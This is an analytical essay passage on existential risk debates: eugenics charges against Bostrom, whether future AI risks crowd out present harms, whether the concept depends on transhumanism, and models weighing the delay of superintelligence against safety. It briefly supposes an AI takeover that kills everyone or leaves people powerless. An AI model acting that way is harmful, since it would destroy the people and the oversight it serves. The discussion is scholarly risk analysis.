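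The passage does not mention race, and Bostrom does not propose that anyone should have fewer children. But as Grba points out, the fear that less intelligent people will outbreed the rest was a standard theme of early eugenics. Bostrom neither mentions that history nor rejects the underlying idea. Rising test scores do not refute it, because better schooling and nutrition could raise scores even during harmful selection. He dismisses the danger mainly because it would take too long. The passage therefore supports the claim that he took a eugenic worry seriously enough to list it, but gives much less support to the claim that eugenics motivated his research. He spends four short paragraphs on the worry in a long paper and concludes that it hardly matters in practice. He has left the wording unchanged in the version on his website.

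In January 2023 Bostrom published the email himself. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he repudiates it completely and says that it did not represent his views "then or now" and that he apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He writes that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care sometimes leads to differences in cognitive capacity, which he calls a moral travesty. He says that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups is outside his field, and he leaves the question to others.

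Grba's complaint that Bostrom failed to withdraw his central claim about race and intelligence is partly fair. Bostrom rejected the email as a whole, which would ordinarily include the claim, but he never wrote that the claim was false, and he declined to rule out a genetic explanation. His statement that the email did not represent his views at the time is also hard to reconcile with the email itself, in which he said he thought the claim was true. He may have been showing off to an audience that enjoyed provocation, but he doesn't say so.

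Bostrom later added to his apology a shortened quotation from the favourable conclusion of Oxford's inquiry. The inquiry was about him and his email, and did not examine whether the study of existential risk has eugenic origins.

In the apology Bostrom also denies supporting eugenics "as the term is commonly understood". He favours wide parental choice over genetic screening, including some uses that would count as enhancement, and in 2014 he had written with Carl Shulman about selecting embryos for intelligence. He therefore openly defends a practice that the broader definition of eugenics would include. A critic can object that many free choices could together put heavy pressure on disabled people and on parents who refuse to choose. That objection deserves an answer, but Bostrom's view is very different from state control of reproduction, and using "eugenics" for both without noting the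 difference would be misleading.

In the Truthdig review, Torres extends the word to Yudkowsky's hopes, calling them "digital eugenics" because posthumans living in computers would replace humanity instead of improving it. The most troubling evidence is a remark in which Yudkowsky wonders whether it would be ethical to have ordinary children once people could have transhuman ones, and compares doing so to deliberately having a disabled child. This resembles older eugenic thinking, in which some kinds of children were better left unborn. But in the same remark Yudkowsky says he sees the case for letting people who are already alive choose eternal youth without upgrading their brains. If those people went on living, that would be hard to reconcile with Torres's conclusion that Yudkowsky's utopia would almost certainly mean the end of our species.

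### Whether future dangers crowd out present harms

Critics can object to the effects of risk research without relying on claims about its motives or origins. Gleiberman borrows the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's argument about "speculative ethics". A writer begins with an "if", such as the possibility that someone will build a superintelligence, and moves to a "then", such as the need for governments to prepare. Once people are debating the preparations, they tend to forget that the "if" was only a possibility. Because governments have limited time and money, less dramatic problems get neglected.

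Gleiberman's example is a 2003 article in which Bostrom wrote that nobody had good grounds for dismissing the possibility of smarter-than-human machines within fifty years. It is not a very good example, because Bostrom presented this as a possibility that deserved serious attention, not as a fact. After the mathematical results of 2026, his cautious claim is easier to defend than the view that the whole subject is science fiction.

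AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that investigates how automated systems affect people, makes a more careful version of the case. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the group, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to calculations, like the one behind Maxipok, that let such risks override everything else. If the future could contain 10 million billion people, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion would count for more than saving a million people today with certainty. Loi and colleagues add that rights and human dignity do not fit into such a sum, so people who rely on it will tend to neglect them.

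This is a serious objection to strong longtermism, but people can worry about AI without that calculation. A 1% chance that AI kills everyone now alive amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, even if future generations count for nothing. A critic who wants to give that danger low priority has to argue that it is very unlikely or that nobody can reduce it. Loi and colleagues point out that the probabilities come from experts' personal judgements about something unprecedented rather than from observed frequencies. That is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but it does not show that the risk is small.

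They also give examples of influence. Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and a fellowship it funded placed Max Katz in the office of Martin Heinrich, who became one of four US senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. To show displacement, however, they would need to know where the money and the senators' time would otherwise have gone. A donor mainly afraid of extinction might have spent the $336 million on preventing pandemics, and none of it on helping people whom an algorithm had unfairly refused a loan.

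Bareis and colleagues look for the effects in politics. In 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about extinction from AI to the European Parliament. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. Critics made a similar charge against the bill, saying that lawmakers were chasing future catastrophes instead of dealing with problems people already had. But the bill would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable, and critics of present harms often ask for similar measures.

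The bill also complicates the suspicion that talk of extinction serves the AI industry. Loi and colleagues argue that companies can safely discuss the end of the world because it does not threaten their profits. If people keep control of AI, the companies go on making money, and if people lose control, money no longer matters. Grba adds that leading companies have used the danger to argue that only firms like themselves should be licensed to build the most powerful systems. Both suspicions are reasonable when applied to companies, but they fit poorly with campaigners who want legal liability. They fit even less well with Yudkowsky and Soares, whose proposed treaty would end the most ambitious part of the business.

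Bareis and colleagues also examined the quality of the research. A search of two large academic databases in September 2024 gave them 188 publications, and after reading these they kept 81 peer-reviewed papers. Many contained bold claims with little support, and few dealt with the power of large technology companies or the infrastructure that AI needs. Some authors tied the danger to machines becoming conscious, and one supposed that an AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality.

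These are fair criticisms of those papers, but they miss the main argument. Bostrom's machine that turns the solar system into a calculator needs only a badly chosen goal and enough ability to pursue it, not consciousness or a fear of death. The review also left out books and blogs, where much of the debate has taken place, to concentrate on peer-reviewed work. It therefore makes a stronger case against the academic literature than against the people who shaped the field.

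Loi and colleagues suggest one way the two concerns could support each other. Human rights violations can weaken democracies, which may then be unable to cooperate when a real threat to humanity appears. They think longtermists neglect this route to disaster because it is harder to model than a misaligned AI, though they accept that the claim needs more research. If they are right, even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to work on some of the harms AI is causing now.

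## Whether the idea of existential risk depends on transhumanist values

Many people use the idea of existential risk simply to mean that everyone might die, which does not require sharing Bostrom's hopes for posthumanity. He defined three of his four original classes of existential risk in terms of posthumanity, but the idea combines several claims, and a person can accept some and reject others.

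### Four premises

The claims that matter here are these:

- Human extinction would be bad.
- Future people count, including those who will exist only if humanity survives.
- Losing humanity's potential for ever can be about as bad as extinction, even if people survive.
- That potential includes becoming posthuman.

Almost everyone accepts that extinction would be bad, but for different reasons. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) describes a distinction between Going Extinct and Being Extinct drawn by Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosophy researcher. Kuhlemann thinks a catastrophe would be bad because of the harm to "living, breathing human beings", not because of the value that would be missing afterwards. On this view, a war that killed all eight billion people alive would be only slightly worse than one that killed 99% of them, because killing the remaining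 80 million would add about 1% to the deaths.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes a thought experiment in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills 100%. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. His argument assumes that the future matters, but it would still hold if future people were just like us.

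The two views differ more sharply on voluntary extinction. In 1874 the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called human extinction the greatest conceivable crime from a utilitarian point of view, and as Beard and Torres point out, he was thinking of a universal refusal to have children. If everyone freely chose not to have children and the last generation lived comfortably, Kuhlemann's reason would give us little reason to object. Some utilitarians would not object either. Jan Narveson thought utilitarians should favour making people happy but be neutral about "making happy people".

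People who are not utilitarians can also care about the distant future, for reasons that don't require anyone to become posthuman. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe some loyalty to the human future as a shared project that includes justice, knowledge, art and the lives of our grandchildren. Others may feel a duty to pass on what their ancestors gave them.

The belief that mere survival is not enough does not depend on transhumanist values either. The paper *‘Humanity’* discusses an example by the philosopher Johann Frick in which the species survives but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". The people in it have probably lost their connection to those who lived before them and those who will live after them. Bostrom describes a small population that lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem and makes no use of its powerful technology, a case he expects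 nearly everyone to judge alike. Someone who wants human beings to stay as they are could call either future a disaster.

Only the premise about posthumans is specifically transhumanist. Bostrom relies on it when he writes that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

### Four cases

In the table, "needed" means the case is hard to call an existential catastrophe without that premise. AI takeover and stagnation each have two rows because the answer depends on what happens to the people.

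| Case | Extinction is bad | Future people count | Lost potential can be as bad as extinction | Potential includes becoming posthuman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic kills everyone | Needed | Makes it worse | Not needed | Not needed |
| AI takeover kills everyone | Needed | Makes it worse | Not needed | Not needed |
| AI takeover leaves people alive but powerless | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
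| Permanent ban on enhancement | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Lasting stagnation in misery | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Lasting stagnation in comfort | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Needed, unless another great hope takes its place |

Future people matter in the last four rows because those losses are existential only if they are permanent. Without life extension, everyone now alive would die before a 150-year ban ended, so a permanent ban would be worse only for people born later.

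An engineered pandemic is the simplest example of a risk that people can fear without having an opinion about posthumans. In 2002 Bostrom imagined a tyrant or terrorist making a virus that spread for a long time before causing symptoms and then killed most of its victims. He cited Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones.

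An AI takeover that killed everyone would be just as plainly a catastrophe to most people. It fits Bostrom's definition less clearly because the AI, like the giant calculating device in his 2002 paper, could count as intelligent life from Earth. Bostrom can still object if the machines use the future badly. He describes a wealthy civilisation of machines without consciousness, in which there would arguably be nobody to enjoy the wealth. But if the machines were conscious and happy, someone who shared Prisco's view of them as our "mind children" might have no objection. Transhumanist values can therefore make this danger look less serious, contrary to the suspicion that people fear it because of those values.

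A ban on enhancement divides people most clearly. Bostrom would call it a crunch, in the terms of his 2002 paper, but someone who thinks enhancement would destroy human dignity could regard the same ban as protecting humanity's potential, even if they agreed with Bostrom on every fact about what it would do.

Bostrom divides stagnation into a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, a plateau on which progress stops, and an endless cycle of collapse and recovery. Collapse could mean hunger and early death, which anyone can deplore. A comfortable plateau is a catastrophe only by comparison with something much better, such as posthuman life or the settlement of other planets. Bostrom adds that a civilisation that never advanced might be unable to leave the Earth before the brightening sun makes it uninhabitable, in perhaps a billion years, though few people would call an end after a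 billion good years premature.

### Fear of extinction without posthumans

People appear to have worried seriously about extinction before there were transhumanists, and for reasons unrelated to transhumanism. This suggests that the idea of existential risk does not depend entirely on transhumanism.

Thomas Moynihan, a historian who worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *X-Risk*, a book about how people discovered that humanity could die out. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, a summary of a podcast interview with him, explains that this discovery took so long because, for most of Western history, thinkers assumed that value could not disappear from the universe. Aristotle thought that people had developed and lost each art and science infinitely often. Immanuel Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the planets we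 can see had inhabitants. If minds are everywhere, or will always return, the end of humanity is no great loss to the universe.

Religious stories about the end of the world did not fill this gap. Moynihan points out that in an apocalypse a god ends the world for a reason, and conscious life usually continues somewhere else. Extinction would serve no purpose, and the universe would continue without us.

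Scientists had to accept that species die out before they could imagine human extinction. In the seventeenth century, the naturalist John Ray saw fossils that matched no known animal and supposed that the animals still lived in unexplored regions. Beard and Torres credit the zoologist Georges Cuvier with showing that mammoths and mastodons had gone extinct, and Darwin later placed humans among the other animals. Moynihan also credits Thomas Bayes's work on probability, which helped people reason numerically about events that had never happened.

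Before people could fear human extinction, they had to learn that it was possible and that nothing guaranteed a replacement for humanity, but neither belief is transhumanist. Moynihan does connect this fear to a hope, since people realized that humanity might have a far greater future at about the same time as they realized it might have none. This helps explain why the same people often hold both ideas. It doesn't show that the fear depends on the hope, which the scientists who warned about nuclear weapons didn't need.

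In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". They feared that radioactive particles would spread around the world, killing a minority suddenly and the majority slowly. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists began meeting in 1957 to discuss how to reduce the danger from nuclear arms.

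By the early 1980s some scientists feared the soot from a nuclear war more than the radiation. Burning cities could send smoke into the stratosphere, where it would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world, an effect called nuclear winter. The idea gained support from a 1980 hypothesis that dust from an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs in much the same way. The astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published a model of nuclear winter in *Science* in 1983, and Sagan wrote in a popular magazine that human extinction was a real possibility. He also counted the generations that would never be born. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who worked with him on the subject, thought scattered survivors might fail to rebuild their numbers and die out over decades or centuries.

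The philosopher John Leslie gave a more abstract reason for concern in *The End of the World* (1996). In his "doomsday argument", each of us reasons as if we were a random sample from all the humans who will ever live. Suppose the total will be either 200 billion or 100 trillion, and the two seem equally likely at first. The chance of being the 100 billionth human is 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 100 trillion if it is large. Someone who turns out to be roughly the 100 billionth human should therefore consider the smaller total 500 times as likely. The argument is very controversial, and in 2002 Bostrom thought it would be a mistake to apply it to our actual situation, but its faults have nothing to do with transhumanism.

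The astronomer Martin Rees warned in *Our Final Century* (2003) about many of the technologies that worried Bostrom, including AI, nanotechnology and engineered diseases. He gave civilisation about a 50% chance of surviving the next hundred years, a figure that Beard and Torres consider of little scientific value. But his warning shows that people could fear these technologies without wanting them to produce posthumans.

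Most of these writers dealt with extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and many dealt with a single threat. Beard and Torres credit Bostrom with considering all such threats together and adding other permanent losses of potential. A transhumanist therefore did much to create the general category, though much of its content was already familiar.

### Three waves of research

Beard and Torres date the study of existential risk as a unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper and divide its history up to 2020 into three waves. Torres is the critic who coined the TESCREAL label with Gebru. Beard and Torres both place themselves in the third wave, so they have an interest in how the history is told, but they are fairly generous to the other approaches.

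The first wave of existential risk research combined transhumanism with total utilitarianism. Beard and Torres argue that these values limited its appeal, since most people who don't share the goal of exploring posthuman life would find the field absurd. Their account fits the arithmetic behind Bostrom's Maxipok rule better than it fits all of his views. In 2003 he objected to painlessly replacing everyone with equally happy people, and a strict total utilitarian would have no objection to that.

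The second wave came from effective altruism and longtermism after 2009. Its members had no prior commitment to transhumanism and chose causes by asking how important, neglected and tractable each one was. Many therefore worked on AI safety without necessarily believing that AI was the most likely cause of catastrophe. They thought an extra researcher or dollar could achieve more there than in a crowded field such as climate change.

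Some people in this wave worried about futures worse than extinction, in which technologically advanced descendants fill space with suffering. Beard and Torres write that such a future appears to be an okay outcome on Bostrom's view. That seems wrong, at least for the 2013 version of his view. Bostrom counts a technologically mature civilisation as an existential catastrophe if it is permanently unable to realise more than a small part of the value it could have had, and a civilisation in which suffering greatly outweighed well-being would meet that definition.

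In the third wave, researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy looked at how global systems fail. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas, who study disaster law and policy, separated hazards from vulnerabilities and exposures. In a volcanic disaster, the eruption is the hazard, the failure of agriculture is the vulnerability, and the loss of sunlight is the exposure that connects them. A fragile civilisation might collapse after quite a small shock, so research that covers only enormous shocks could miss the danger.

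Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk proposed a similar analysis in 2018. They asked which vital system a threat would break, how the damage would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or contain it. A regional famine threatens humanity only if its effects spread far beyond the region. Researchers can do this analysis without deciding what the best possible future would contain. Many in the third wave refer to "human extinction" or "civilisation collapse", or use the broader term "global catastrophic risk".

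Beard and Torres caution that the waves are not cohesive groups or schools of thought. Many scholars have moved between them without noticing much change in their thinking, and the later waves did not replace the earlier ones. For example, Beard and Torres discuss later work by Bostrom and Sandberg, both transhumanists, under the third wave, although they think Bostrom still concentrated too much on hazards. They also estimate that a large portion of the field's scholars, perhaps a significant majority, were longtermist effective altruists at the time of writing. The field therefore had reasons to continue that did not depend on transhumanism, but many of its members still relied on controversial views about the value of the future.

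### From posthumanity to potential

In 2013, before Toby Ord offered a simpler definition, Bostrom replaced his earlier classes of existential risk with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. He defined the new classes by whether humanity reaches technological maturity and what becomes of it afterwards, instead of by whether it becomes posthuman. A mature civilisation would be able to enhance human biology, copy brains into computers and build superintelligent minds, but it would not have to. People who could become posthuman and chose not to would therefore not count as stagnant, though Bostrom might still say they had wasted most of their potential.

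In 2015, Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt instead defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, in order to include disasters from which humanity escapes by luck. Suppose a totalitarian world government has a 90% chance of lasting forever but happens to fall after fifty years. Bostrom's definition excludes this case because the loss was not permanent, while theirs includes it because most of the future's expected value was lost when the government took power. But to apply their definition to a ban on enhancement, one must first decide how much posthuman life would be worth.

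In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) returned to the idea of potential, defining an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as one that threatens such destruction. The definition mentions neither posthumans nor technological maturity. On the book's opening page, Ord hopes that future generations will have time to end disease, poverty and injustice, goals that hardly anyone would oppose.

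The posthuman element remains, but is now optional. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's explanation that he does not mean to exclude "successors to Homo sapiens" and refers to humanity because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, Ord also hopes we can "grow into something even more amazing". A transhumanist can take this to mean posthumans, while another reader may think of a wiser and fairer human society.

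This helps people with different hopes work together, but they may later discover that they disagree about which futures to avoid. The disagreement has little effect on Ord's estimates. According to Hear This Idea, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, including about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. His list has no separate entry for stagnation or a ban on enhancement, so someone who gave no value to posthuman life could still fear nearly everything on it.

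### Keeping options open

Concern about extinction therefore does not depend on transhumanist values. But counting permanent restraint or comfortable stagnation as an existential catastrophe requires a further premise about what humanity could become and how much that would be worth.

The best objection to this conclusion appeals to uncertainty instead of transhumanist values. Bostrom argues that we may be badly confused about what is valuable. If a perfectly reliable genie offered people any future they wanted, they might all agree on one that looked best at the time but was terrible. They should therefore protect their ability to learn more and change course. A permanent ban on enhancement would close off a large range of futures before anyone knew what they were worth. Even someone who saw only a 10% chance that posthuman life would be far better than ours would have a reason not to rule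 it out permanently.

The objection shows that the further premise can be much weaker than transhumanism. A person only has to believe that posthuman life might be good, not that it would be. But some premise of this kind is still needed, because losing an option is not always bad. Permanently ending slavery would close off many possible societies, and hardly anyone would call that a catastrophe. Opponents of enhancement who are as sure of their view as most people are that slavery is wrong will not be persuaded by an appeal to uncertainty.

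Enhancement could also close off options. Parents who altered their children's motives might have descendants who no longer cared about things we value and had no wish to recover them. Bostrom partly allows for this, since he wants humanity to gain intelligence and power without corrupting its values. People who are uncertain therefore have reason to avoid both an irreversible ban on enhancement and irreversible changes to human nature. They could still support a ban that later generations could repeal.

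## What delaying technology costs and what it protects

Even a ban that later generations could repeal does harm while it lasts, because people die of diseases that better medicine might have cured. On some moral views, the harm also includes the loss of everyone who would have lived if humanity had spread into space sooner. Bostrom tried to estimate their number in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), and concluded that a utilitarian who cares about them should still put safety far ahead of speed. The choice between safety and speed is much closer for someone who cares only about people already alive, and Bostrom published a working paper about that case in 2026.

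### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, a little more than the Earth's present population, 10²³ people could live there at once. If each of them lives for a century, every century in which nobody settles the region means 10²³ fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay means more than 10¹³, or ten trillion, fewer lives.

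Counting simulated minds makes the figure much larger. Bostrom cites an estimate that a planet-sized computer drawing on a star's energy could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and assumes that a human brain needs about 10¹⁷. Each star could then power 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. That makes 10³⁸ lives a century, or about 3 × 10²⁸ a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

These figures seem to be a reason to develop technology faster. Even on the low estimate, bringing space settlement forward by one second would add ten trillion lives, which hardly any charity could match.

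Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion because extinction removes the whole future, while a year's delay removes only one year of it. Suppose humanity has a probability *p* of dying out early, otherwise has *T* years ahead of it, and delays settlement by *d* years. The expected length of the settled future is (1 − *p*)(*T* − *d*). If *T* is a billion years, lowering *p* by one percentage point adds about ten million years, so it is worth a delay of at least that long. Galaxies last for billions of years, and no policy is likely to delay technology by more than decades. Bostrom therefore tells utilitarians to "Minimize existential risk!", which is close to the Maxipok rule he had proposed a year earlier.

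The number of lives per century cancels out of this comparison because it multiplies both sides. Someone who doubts that people will ever leave the solar system can set *T* to the billion years the Earth may stay habitable and get the same answer. The huge numbers matter only when a utilitarian compares extinction with something else, such as malaria. Later writers have mostly used them that way. *Astronomical waste*, a reference page for effective altruists, notes that they typically use the phrase for the loss from never expanding into space rather than from expanding late.

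### Objections to the large numbers

Bostrom counts people who never exist as a loss. He assumes that their lives would be worth living, that one person's happiness counts no less because many others are happy too, and that a good thing is worth the same whenever it happens. He thinks the argument still holds if these assumptions are loosened somewhat. But anyone who agrees with Jan Narveson that creating happy people is morally neutral will not count an unsettled star as a loss, because no one exists who is deprived of a life there.

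Adding up happiness without limit also leads to what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: for any large population of very happy people, some vastly larger population would be better even though its members' lives were barely worth living. Most people find that hard to accept. But anyone who gives no weight to creating a happy person has to explain why it would be wrong to create a miserable one. Someone can think that losing the future would be terrible without thinking that it would be 10²⁰ times worse than losing everyone alive.

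Very large values also cause trouble when people multiply them by very small probabilities. If 10²³ people live in each century for a billion years, the future contains 10³⁰ lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would then be worth ten billion expected lives, more than the present population. A project with practically no chance of achieving anything would therefore outrank saving everyone alive. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging", and Bostrom later wrote a dialogue about it. In it, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an immense reward tomorrow. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can name a reward big enough that handing over the wallet seems to have the higher expected value.

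This is a good objection to a fundraiser who defends a hopeless project by pointing to 10³⁰ lives. It has less force when governments are deciding whether to slow down AI, because many informed people put the risk at several per cent or more, which is high enough to take seriously without Pascal's reasoning.

Another problem is that Bostrom's calculation assumes a future of a billion years, which works if humanity gets through a dangerous period and is then fairly safe. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents an economic model in which the risk of extinction, like the risk of individual death, leads planners to give the future less weight. If the risk of extinction stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would last 1,000 years on average, and a one-off reduction of one percentage point would be worth about ten years' delay, instead of Bostrom's ten million.

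A superintelligence might lower that background risk, which gives even people who care mostly about the far future a reason to hurry. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the danger of launching a superintelligence against the dangers that build up while people wait, and was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Toby Ord's estimates imply roughly a 7% chance of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI over the next century, or about 0.07% a year. Suppose a superintelligence would end those dangers but had a 20% chance of causing extinction itself. A year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the 20% by at least about 0.06 percentage points. Ord's figures are rough judgements, but the result suggests that delay harms future generations mainly through the chance that something else kills us first, and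 that the stars left unused during the delay hardly matter.

### If only existing people count

At the end of the 2003 paper, Bostrom considers a "person-affecting" utilitarian, whose obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. If those people can expect only ordinary lifespans, sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of them. Bostrom thinks this loss is comparable to those from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not override everything else.

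The stakes are higher if some people now alive could survive long enough to benefit from advanced technology. Given forecasters' poor record, Bostrom thought nobody should put the chance of this below about 1%. He admitted that wealth seems to add little to happiness after a point, and that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. But future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, which need not lose their value so quickly. Existing people would then have far more to lose, whether from extinction or from dying of old age shortly before the breakthrough. Bostrom concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance speed against safety, whereas a total utilitarian, who counts all possible lives, should always choose safety.

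Suppose, for illustration, that 0.75% of people die each year, that superintelligence would end all such deaths at once, and that launching it has a 20% chance of killing everyone. If developers launch it today, each person has an 80% chance of surviving. If they wait a year, only 99.25% of people are still alive at the launch. To keep everyone's overall chance at 80%, the chance of surviving the launch has to rise to 80 ÷ 99.25, or 80.6%. The delay therefore saves lives on balance only if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. With eight billion people, a cut of that size would save about 48 million lives on average, as many as the delay would lose.

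For a total utilitarian who expects a billion-year future and ignores other dangers, the same delay is worthwhile even if it cuts the risk by less than one part in a billion. To benefit existing people, it must cut the risk by about 7.5 million times as much. A policy that reduced the risk by a tenth of a percentage point for each year of delay would easily satisfy the total utilitarian but leave people now alive worse off.

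The 20% in this example is within the range that prominent people have suggested. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes two such estimates. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. Both estimates include outcomes other than extinction. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. At that level of risk, a year's delay has to cut the danger by only about 0.4 percentage points, because fewer of the people who die during the wait would have survived an early launch.

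People of different ages also have conflicting interests, which the average doesn't show. By the same method, an 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying within the year should accept a year's delay only if it lowers the technology's risk by almost nine percentage points, while a healthy ten-year-old with a one in 10,000 chance of dying should accept it for a reduction of less than a hundredth of a point.

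The calculation leaves out a good deal:

- It counts a death at 90 the same as a death at nine.
- It assumes that a superintelligence would save everyone immediately, although people would still have to make the treatments and distribute them. If only half of those who would otherwise die were saved, the required cut would fall to about 0.3 points.
- It gives no weight to what people want to happen after their own deaths, such as for their grandchildren to have children.
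- It ignores futures worse than death, in which whoever controls the AI, or the AI itself, keeps people in permanent servitude.
- It ignores other catastrophes that a superintelligence might prevent, which would make delay more costly.

A delay might also last longer than planned. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably turn into an "AI winter". If a one-year pause became a ten-year delay, it would have to cut the risk by about 6.3 percentage points to be worthwhile. This is a reasonable worry, though researchers would also have ten years to make AI safer if their funding continued.

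### The argument from deaths by ageing

The transhumanist case for speed rests mainly on the number of people who die of old age. De Grey's figure of more than 100,000 a day comes to over 36 million a year, so ageing kills roughly as many people every two years as died in the Second World War. Bringing a cure forward by a year would prevent deaths on that scale, which is one of More's main reasons for opposing a pause in AI development.

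Some people reply that death after a full life is no tragedy. In his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view, on which life beyond about 70 adds little. He suspects that it appeals to people in large part because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives even in bad conditions, but little evidence about whether a 700th year would be worth as much as a 30th.

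De Grey's argument supports research on ageing, but it supports superintelligence only if nothing safer would work in time. Bostrom recognises this, writing that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer AI, since most of us would still be alive. A supporter of life extension can therefore consistently want medicine to advance quickly and superintelligence to advance slowly, an example of the differential technological development that Bostrom has recommended since 2002.

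The plan depends on biologists making progress they have not yet made. Bostrom hopes that AI short of superintelligence might help them, and takes this as a reason to start any pause as late as possible. Several commenters on the LessWrong version of the paper suggested cryonics as another way to wait, because deaths during a pause might not be final if doctors could later revive frozen patients. Bostrom replied that present methods might already preserve people well enough, but that hardly anyone uses them.

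### Bostrom's 2026 model

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out the person-affecting case in detail. It is partly a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who hold that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and who want a treaty to stop its development. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

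Bostrom begins with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. With a superintelligence to guide medicine, their yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that everyone dies. This is true for any *x* below 97%. International Business Times UK reported the 1,400-year figure in *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) and noted that it was theoretical. Bostrom chose it to illustrate the reasoning, and the highest acceptable risk depends heavily on it. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, that limit would be 33%.

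The arithmetic is correct, but few people would base a decision on it. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years of life, slightly more than 40, but hardly anyone would accept a 97% chance of immediate death to get it. Bostrom agrees that most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and he allows for this in later versions of the model.

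Developers can also wait while safety research continues. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after a success, *p*₀ the risk of catastrophe today and *r* the continuous rate at which research reduces it. The delay that gives existing people the longest expected lives is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Some of Bostrom's results are:

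| Yearly reduction in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The reductions are proportional, so a 10% reduction lowers a 20% risk to 18% in the first year. Long delays make sense only when the danger is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. A short delay is enough if research is very fast, and if it is very slow, people die during the delay while the risk barely falls.

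The model exaggerates how quickly people now alive are dying. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the next year, more than three times as many as his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies. Actual death rates are low for most people now and rise as they age.

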